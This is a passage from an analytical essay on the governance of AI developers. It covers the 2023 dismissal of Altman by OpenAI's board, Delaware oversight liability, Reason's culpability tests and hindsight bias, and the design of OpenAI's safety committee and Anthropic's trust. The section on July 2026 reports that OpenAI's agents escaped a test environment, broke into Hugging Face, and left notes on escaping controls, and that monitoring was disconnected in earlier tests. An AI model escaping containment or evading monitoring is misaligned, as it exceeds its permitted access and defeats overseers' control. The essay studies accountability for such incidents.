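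Whether the board should have warned Microsoft in advance is harder to judge. Evan Epstein, a governance expert at UC Law San Francisco, told MacLellan that the investors' surprise showed how little governance OpenAI had. But Nadella backed Altman throughout, and a warning several days ahead might have reached Altman. An hour's notice, with reasons and a named successor, would have carried less risk, but it would not have changed Microsoft's interest in keeping the people who built its most important AI products. Nadella said he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep them from going to Google or Musk.

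The old board evidently had some advisers, because WilmerHale interviewed them, but it is not known what advice they gave or when. An experienced lawyer could have told the directors which examples they could safely publish and how to answer claims that they were breaching their duties. Toner's reported answer to the executives may have been defensible for a nonprofit director, but it also gave them reason to think the board would let the company collapse, and people who expect a collapse have good reason to leave early.

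A staged inquiry would have dealt with the weakness that WilmerHale identified most clearly, and it was possible despite the need for haste. The four directors could have used the same votes to remove Altman and Brockman from the board only, which would have ended any threat to their majority. They could then have put Altman on paid leave, hired outside lawyers, and promised a decision in, say, six weeks. Kwon and the other witnesses could have confirmed or corrected the memo, and Altman could have replied to it.

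Employees might have revolted over a suspension too. Altman would have had six weeks to gather support, and four days were enough when he was dismissed. But staff have less reason to resign while they are waiting for a decision than when they think it is final, and Microsoft would have found it more awkward to hire Altman while he still worked for OpenAI. If the inquiry had found Murati's account wrong, the directors would also have avoided dismissing him on bad evidence.

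The directors could not have removed some of the obstacles by preparing better that week. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that it would cost $25 billion to pay employees for their shares, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure averages about $32 million each for 770 people, though the real amounts must have varied widely. A planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion was also at risk. The board, whose independent members held no shares, was asking employees to risk a great deal of money for reasons it would not describe.

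Microsoft was a credible alternative for OpenAI's staff because it already had much of what they would need. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft had rights to all the technology OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence. The researchers could have changed employers and continued much the same work. OpenAI could have bargained for narrower rights in negotiating the deal, but by November its directors could only try to persuade staff not to leave for Microsoft.

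## How to tell a good-faith failure from misconduct

Sam Altman has attributed his trouble with OpenAI's old board to misunderstandings, while two of the directors who dismissed him blamed lies. Settling a dispute like this requires a test that doesn't depend on which side you already trust. Delaware's courts have a test for when directors are liable for failed oversight, and accident investigators have one for whether to discipline a person or repair a system.

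### What Delaware's courts ask

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties. The leading case concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996, he wrote that directors must try to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for bringing them information. But he thought they should be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, because only that would show a lack of good faith.

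The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, the bank had reporting procedures, but an employee had not followed them. The court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit. It held that directors are liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) notes the court's view that even good-faith oversight will not always stop employees from committing crimes.

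Shareholders had more success in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A listeria outbreak from Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off over a third of its staff. A lower court had dismissed the suit because it thought the shareholders were complaining about how well the company's reporting system worked, not whether one existed.

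The Supreme Court reversed that decision because it saw no sign of a board-level system for monitoring food safety. The directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing from management about the subject, and no schedule for discussing it, according to JD Supra. Blue Bell nominally followed federal food safety rules, but this did not show that its directors were monitoring food safety themselves. A court can infer a lack of good faith if a board makes no effort to stay informed about an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", a phrase from the ruling quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

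Two years later, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliners had crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. Zurn let the shareholders' claim proceed on both of the grounds in *Stone*. The shareholders alleged that the directors had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two crashes (The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021)). The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

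Neither ruling established that any director acted in bad faith. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support a claim. But the rulings show what a plausible claim looks like, and an AI developer with no board-level process for hearing about dangerous models would closely resemble Blue Bell.

Because OpenAI's board has a safety committee, shareholders suing its directors would probably have to show that the committee did nothing, or that directors saw warning signs and consciously ignored them. A committee that never hears of an incident may therefore be legally safer than one that hears of it and waits a week, as long as the board made a real attempt to set up a reporting system.

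### Why most good-faith failures carry no liability

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, and a careless director can breach the duty of care without acting in bad faith. But Delaware lets a company's founding certificate free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Large companies commonly use this option. The law doesn't allow this protection for disloyalty or bad faith, and *Stone* treated a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty. Suits over failed oversight therefore usually depend on what directors knew and intended.

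This leniency is defensible because outside directors work part-time, and few would accept the job if one missed warning could cost them their savings. Those who did accept might block every risky project. But the leniency also means a director who skims the papers and overlooks an obvious danger may owe nothing.

People harmed by an AI model would get little from such a suit, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and the money goes to the company, as it did at Boeing. At OpenAI's nonprofit, enforcement falls mainly to Delaware's attorney general. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations also says that directors owe no duty to people just because they are meant to gain from the public benefit.

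Another obstacle is that courts apply the *Caremark* standard more readily to illegal conduct than to bad business risks. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, including the claim that they had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis. Until recently, hardly any law dealt with how a developer tested its models, so a badly contained test would have looked like a business risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes it a little easier to argue otherwise, because a developer that departs from its published framework may now be breaking the law.

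In 2023 a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The executives' duty could matter more at an AI developer than the directors' duty, because executives get most of the warnings first. They are still liable for breaching it only if they acted in bad faith.

### James Reason's questions

The British psychologist James Reason wanted to help organisations decide when to punish an employee after an accident. If they punished every mistake, staff would hide mistakes, and if they never punished anyone, staff would see reckless colleagues get away with it. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he proposed a series of questions, slightly simplified here:

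1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had they taken drugs or alcohol, or were they ill? If so, the answer depends on the circumstances, such as whether they were taking prescribed medicine.
3. Did they knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear, workable and correct, they may have been reckless. Otherwise the organisation shares the fault.
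4. Would a comparable person in the same position have done the same? If not, and they had adequate training and experience, they may have been negligent.
5. Do they have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need retraining even if this mistake was blameless.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. An investigator can ask the person's colleagues whether they are sure they would have acted differently. If they aren't, replacing the person probably won't prevent the next accident.

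The substitution test is stricter than Delaware's in one respect. If a director honestly misreads a test result that almost any other director would have understood, the director fails the substitution test. But a Delaware court would probably order no damages, because the director did not act in bad faith.

The test is too lenient, though, when everyone in a field has the same bad habit. NASA's engineers could truthfully have said that their colleagues would have accepted the same O-ring damage. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand considered a similar defence from the owners of two tugs, which had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. If AI developers all monitor their tests poorly,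 an investigator should also ask people who run other hazardous experiments, such as work with dangerous viruses, whether they would have accepted the same monitoring.

### How outcomes distort judgement

Colleagues can also be too harsh, because they usually know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by having people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He gave them four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been. One group was not told the result, and each of the other groups was told that a different one of the four had happened.

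In an experiment by Fischhoff, people who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The two groups also considered different facts in the passage relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated how well they would have predicted it. Telling an investigator to ignore the outcome may therefore not help much.

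Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) found a similar problem among experts. They asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 real cases in which something had gone wrong. For each case they wrote a second version in which the care was identical but the outcome was switched from recovery to permanent injury, or vice versa. Each reviewer saw only one version and did not know the purpose of the study.

The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

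Another experiment was closer to a safety committee's work. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About 24 per cent of those who judged beforehand said it should. Among those told that a flood had followed, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not paying.

A bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence if little else is known. Suppose that one engineer in five is careless, and that careless engineers have three times as many accidents as others. After an accident, the chance that the engineer was careless rises from 20 to about 43 per cent:

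(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

But an investigator who has a full description of what the engineer did should judge those actions rather than the outcome. The anaesthetists had a description of the care, and the injury still influenced their judgment.

A fairer substitution test would hide the outcome from participants. For example, investigators could give engineers at other companies a set of real security alerts, including one that preceded an intrusion, and ask which tests they would have stopped.

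### OpenAI's board in 2023

The published summary of WilmerHale's review includes no finding on whether Altman told the truth, so it does not contradict the former directors on the main issue. It reports a breakdown in trust, which could have happened because Altman lied or because the directors wrongly believed he had.

The sworn accounts are far more specific. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" that included resistance to oversight, lies, and worries among senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra. One of the former insiders who testified that day described "a toxic culture of lying" (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*). The witnesses risked prosecution if they knowingly lied, but they had been on one side of a bitter dispute, and some of what they knew was second-hand. WilmerHale saw much more evidence than the public has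 seen. Outsiders therefore have better grounds for believing that the directors sincerely distrusted Altman than for deciding whether he deceived them.

The two tests can be applied to Altman's disputed statement to the board that a joint safety panel had approved three GPT-4 enhancements. If he knew it was false, he has no excuse under either test, because a chief executive should know without a written procedure that lying to the board is wrong. If he was mistaken, the result of the substitution test depends on whether another competent chief executive might have made the same mistake. That is plausible if the panel reported its decisions informally, but much less plausible if he had a written record of them.

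Altman's outside investments raise a separate question of loyalty. At the trial, Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Minutes could settle much of this question, because they can show whether Altman disclosed an interest and left the decision to others, as he says he does.

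The directors who dismissed Altman do fairly well under Delaware's test, which penalises directors for consciously ignoring warning signs, because they acted on them. A court might have been less sympathetic about the years before the dismissal if the board really had no regular way to learn about safety reviews except from the chief executive.

The directors do worse on the substitution test. More experienced directors would probably have spoken to the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo before dismissing a chief executive. Under Reason's scheme, an investigator must then ask about training and experience, and Sutskever himself blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. That makes negligence a less likely explanation and shifts some responsibility to whoever assembled the board, including Altman, although inexperienced directors can still hire a lawyer and listen to the advice.

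### What the Musk v. Altman jury decided

The May 2026 verdict did not resolve any of this. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours (Michigan Public, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

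The jurors did not need to decide whom to believe about the events of 2023, so the verdict does not clear Altman of lying to the board or show that they disbelieved Toner and McCauley. The trial's main contribution to the dispute is the testimony.

### Misconduct at OpenAI in July 2026?

On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". They wrote to Altman that OpenAI had failed to check that its test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They considered the company "on notice of the risks", citing press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

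The Republican attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They demanded that the company preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one responsibly. OpenAI told Fox News that it took their questions seriously and would send them its technical report (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama, which had signed the letter, opened its own investigation later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

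In its technical report, OpenAI gave a more innocent explanation. It said it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time, and that the models' behaviour resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

The attorneys general wrote before that report came out, so they did not know that on-call staff had linked an alert to the hacking test on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. That fact strengthens the claim that OpenAI was on notice. But a company can be on notice without any one person understanding the danger. Different people at OpenAI saw different signs, so their combined knowledge makes the company look much better informed than any of the people who made the decisions.

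The letter refers to the company's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure safety, which leaves room for both explanations. Inability could be a good-faith failure, while unwillingness is closer to misconduct.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety. But he also wrote that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. He may not have to prove which, because California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof of intent to deceive, and he is suing OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, not individual directors. He could therefore win without showing that any particular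 person acted in bad faith. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and court-ordered changes at the company.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes the description "rare and unexpected" harder to accept, but much depends on when OpenAI learned of these cases. After the intrusion, the company searched millions of past runs using improved methods. If it discovered most of the 80 cases in that search, they show that its earlier monitoring was poor, but they could not have served as a warning in June. If staff knew of the cases when they happened, they are strong evidence that the company disregarded the danger.

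OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This defence is roughly the substitution test, and it has some force because other developers found incidents of their own. But Learned Hand's answer to the tug owners also applies here. OpenAI already monitored much of its other work, so the precaution was available.

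Reason's questions have different answers for different people at OpenAI. The staff on call on 27 June do not seem to have broken any procedure, because OpenAI had not yet listed the behaviour that staff must escalate. We do not know whether their peers would have stopped the test, because OpenAI has not published what the alert looked like or how many harmless ones the staff had recently handled. The executives are harder to excuse, because they put the release schedule ahead of employees' emailed warnings about monitoring. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If he can show that executives knew of a clear and workable policy and broke it, their conduct would probably count as reckless under Reason's third question.

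A Delaware court could hardly find that directors on the safety committee consciously ignored warnings unless there was evidence that they had received some, and OpenAI has published no such evidence.

### When people choose the structure

Structural explanations can let powerful people off too easily. Someone drew the reporting lines, set the schedule and decided what to monitor, and often the same person benefited from the result. A chief executive who would rather not know about problems can avoid hearing about them, without anyone lying, by leaving reporting duties vague. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the problem of many hands (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. On this view, calling the Hugging Face incident a failure of escalation obscures the fact that someone decided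 to save time.

An incomplete structural explanation can do what the objection says, but a structural explanation need not end the search for responsible people, because it can lead investigators to an earlier decision. They can ask Reason's questions about the executive who left a gap in the reporting lines as well as about an engineer who misread an alert. For the executive, the questions are whether they knew about the gap and had the power to close it, and whether a comparable executive would have left it open.

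The date somebody pointed out the problem is especially important. Leaving a gap open may be an honest oversight until then, but afterwards it is a choice, though it could still be a reasonable one. The Boeing ruling follows a similar logic, since the first crash gave the directors a warning they could not claim to have missed. Executives at OpenAI received a similar warning in the employees' emails about monitoring, as did OpenAI's old board when ChatGPT's launch surprised it.

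Knowing about a weakness doesn't prove misconduct. A developer might know of 50 weaknesses and have enough security staff to fix ten this quarter. If one of the unfixed weaknesses later causes an accident, the warning about it will look damning, and few people will read the other 49 warnings. The executives may still have ranked the list sensibly. The best evidence is the reasons they wrote down at the time, including what they thought each repair would require and which risks they considered worse.

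A company can also hold people responsible for the structure while protecting the staff who report problems. It can promise not to punish engineers who promptly admit an honest mistake, and require the executive who receives the report to answer it in writing by a fixed date. An executive who missed that deadline could no longer blame the reporting lines.

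## How today's oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are built

Judging whether an executive neglected a duty is easier if the rules specify who had to tell whom about what. The main public source of such rules for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a pair of agreements that the company made with California and Delaware in October 2025. For Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the main public sources are the company's founding certificate and the prospectus for its share listing in November 2026.

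OpenAI's committee can hold back a particular model, while Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's directors. The same four questions help show how either body might fail: what people must tell it, what it may decide, when it acts, and who carries out its decisions.

### The committee's powers

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would do charitable work and have no special power over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed the company to change the plan. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The statement calls the nonprofit's right to approve safety decisions the most important improvement.

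The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and the commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice secured are very similar:

- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, separate from the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business.
- The PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
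- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all meetings of that board and its committees.
- The PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

OpenAI writes its own release thresholds, so it matters that the committee can halt a release that meets them. A model might pass every test in the *Preparedness Framework* and still worry the committee, perhaps because staff rushed the tests or because nobody listed the danger. The committee can then stop the release without showing that anyone broke a rule, and it keeps this power even if management loosens the framework.

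The strongest measure named in the agreement is halting a release. OpenAI has not published how far the committee's approval right extends, so it is unclear whether the committee could also halt a training run or an internal test.

### What reaches the committee

The chair, Zico Kolter, has the clearest right to information. He must receive everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security. Executives therefore can't brief the PBC's board on a dangerous model and leave him out. But if nobody tells the board that models have taken over a server, the agreement does not require anyone to tell Kolter either.

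Under a separate services agreement, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the committee could therefore have its own researchers to read incident logs and repeat tests.

There is no public sign that the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has its own staff. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had no chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain. Asked at the Musk trial about staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation, said the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Directors who see safety as the company's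 job may not think to ask the company for staff to check it, though the question was about research, so Taylor's answer doesn't show that he had forgotten the committee.

The California agreement sets no timetable for the committee's work. Kolter has referred to a "final review", so the committee evidently acts before a release. The agreement doesn't name any incident that would require the committee to meet between releases. The board resolution of September 2024 that set out the committee's authority might do so, as might the committee's contract with the PBC, but neither document has been published. At least one outside authority, California's attorney general, has a right to a copy of the contract.

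### Two requests for delay

The committee's known record comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had made two formal requests to delay a model, that there were further delays when it asked for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee affects decisions. The committee's requests for data may be as useful as the formal delays, because they let it postpone a release before deciding whether the model is dangerous.

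The committee's strictness is harder to judge because the public doesn't know which releases it delayed, for how long or why. Two formal requests in ten reviews would suggest a stricter committee than two in fifty, but even the lower rate could be right if nearly all the models were ready. A company can accept a short delay much more easily than a refusal, and Kolter's testimony doesn't show how OpenAI would respond if the committee blocked a finished model indefinitely while competitors sold similar ones.

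Management has to carry out the committee's decisions. If it refused, the nonprofit could try to enforce the contract or could replace the PBC's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. California's attorney general could take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. These remedies would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the next morning. But the committee would be asking employees to accept only a postponed launch, which is less than the old board asked in November 2023, when it tried to replace the chief executive.

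### Nearly the same people on two boards

The nonprofit controls the PBC mainly through its power to appoint and remove directors. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so replacing that board over a bad safety decision would require most of them to vote to remove themselves.

Directors with both roles must also keep two sets of duties separate, and Not For Private Gain doubted that even honest, well-informed people could do so consistently. The agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

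The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's growth. At the restructuring it received about 26 per cent of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The rule that directors must consider only the mission doesn't entirely remove this problem, because a director could sincerely believe that a richer nonprofit would do more for humanity.

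Another of the group's concerns seems less serious. The PBC's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, so they might dismiss those who care too much about the mission. But the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the nonprofit alone appoints the replacements. If votes are proportional to shares and the nonprofit still has 26 per cent, the others would need the support of about 90 per cent of their own shares:

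66.7 / (100 − 26) ≈ 0.90.

The agreements also required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In early September, Not For Private Gain reported that the company had not yet named one. The two directors OpenAI added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI may have met the deadline soon afterwards. *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine shared directors out of 11, which leaves two who serve only on the nonprofit's board. The second may be Paul Christiano, who joined the safety committee in September. Two directors can't outvote nine on the full board, but they could have considerable influence on a small committee.

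The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared by early September 2026, and the first was due at about the same time as the new director. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover the committee's work. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include when the committee had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it had learned of incidents.

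The group also checked all 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, largely because there was no public sign of a breach. It considered three potentially breached, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, and could not give a clear verdict on most of the rest. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so OpenAI might dispute some of these judgements. But the eight presumptions show how little an outsider can verify, even if the company is keeping its promises.

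### Why Anthropic set up a trust

Anthropic presents its trust as a remedy for a weakness in ordinary corporate governance. Shareholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also consider the interests of the public, but the public has no similar power over them. A director who delayed a profitable model to protect the public would be acting lawfully, but shareholders might still remove that director.

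Anthropic therefore gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to choose some of its directors. The trust holds Class T shares, a special class that pays no dividends and carries the right to elect and remove those directors. This power grew as time passed and Anthropic raised money. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that by October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats.

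Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor executives have a vote. By October 2026, the only one of the original five still serving was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Christiano was also one of the five, before he joined OpenAI's board.

Shah's colleagues that month were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no evidence that the prospect of this job influenced him as a trustee, but his move shows that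 trustees who own no shares could still have a financial reason to stay on good terms with management.

### What the trustees can do

The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society, as Kahn reports. They do not approve models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. In July 2026 Anthropic nevertheless described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Any such check is mostly indirect, because the trustees choose the directors, who supervise the executives, who decide what to do with a model.

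Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions. Anthropic's original description mentions only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The trustees could then ask the directors they elected to vote against the action, which might in effect block it if those directors agreed.

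According to loops, the actions that require notice include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. Both concern who controls the company or its technology, and neither would cover a badly isolated test like the one at OpenAI in July 2026. The trustees' original right to request information would help only if they knew what to ask for.

The trustees can elect or remove a director without management's help, but their influence over a particular model is much less certain. Suppose that each director elected by the trust would independently support the trustees on some question nine times in ten, and that the other three directors would always oppose them. With all seven seats filled, the trustees would win the vote only if all four of their directors supported them, which would happen about 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4).

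In early October 2026, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of Anthropic's board because one of their seats was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May, and the trustees had not yet replaced him. If the three remaining trust directors voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have the casting vote. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority by filling the seat, so they were at least partly responsible for this weakness.

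Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's SSC is a board committee that oversees safety and risk. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold seats that the trust fills. Narasimhan has worked in an industry that tests dangerous products before selling them, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they probably depend on others to explain a model's test results.

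### What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October for its listing, preserves the trust's main power, which is to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic also remains a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic's seven co-founders gained a new power to fill the board seats that the trust doesn't, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. A company they own receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of those directors. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

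Public investors can buy a share of the profits but have little say over the company, which is one of the main criticisms Kahn reports. This partly helps safety oversight, since investors can't remove directors for delaying a model. But it also makes the founders harder to challenge, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the company's chief executive and president.

The listing also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because the trust controls most of the board seats. Controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust's power is meant to check management, but here it gave a manager a role in choosing directors. The effect may be small if the trustees keep making their own choices for the seats they control.

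### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the details of its trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree to most amendments. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that such a structure is rarely right on the first try. This is a good reason to allow amendments. If the trustees turned out to be incompetent, or chose incompetent successors, a trust that nobody could change would be dangerous. But shareholders might also want to overrule the trustees for doing their job.

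*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, because shareholders could apparently overrule it and the company had not published the details. As of 7 October 2026, loops had found no way in the founding certificate for shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that the procedure must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

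The founders' new votes change who has this power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The exact terms matter, but a simple example shows the effect of a large block of votes. Suppose that changing the trust required 75 per cent of all shareholders' votes and that the founders' 50.1 per cent counted towards it. The founders would then need about half of the remaining votes:

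(75 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 0.50.

Everyone else together would have only 49.9 per cent, so they could not change the trust without the founders. Under such a rule, the listing would protect the trustees from outside investors but leave them more exposed to the people who run the company.

If Mowshowitz is right, employees could decide the outcome of a conflict between the founders and the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees sided with the chief executive, although they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to support the trustees, especially in a dispute about safety, but they would need to hear the trustees' reasons.

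Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. After most of them have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. This would make it difficult for investors to replace the board quickly. The prospectus also provides for the possibility that someone without Anthropic's mission obtains the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, although these let them weigh profits alongside the public interest.

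### Is the trust a safety body?

Mowshowitz also criticises the trust for looking like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support him, since none of the four in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. The first group did include Christiano, who founded an organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions.

Anthropic could reply that the trustees don't need to read test results. It expects them to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, for instance by making sure leaders have an incentive to test models for catastrophic risks rather than put speed to market first. Choosing directors takes judgement about people, and Shah and Bernanke have run large institutions. Both have also worked outside the AI industry, so they may be less likely to share its assumptions about which warning signs are normal.

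That defence works for the trustees' role in choosing directors but less well for their role as advisers on AI risk. A trustee who can't assess a technical explanation has to decide whether to believe the person giving it. The trust, which had a vacancy in October, would be stronger with at least one member who could tell when an explanation was incomplete.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. Trustees who disagreed with management could say so publicly there, though a yearly commentary in a company report is not much use for an urgent warning. OpenAI's agreement requires a yearly report from the company but doesn't give the SSC its own section.

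### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

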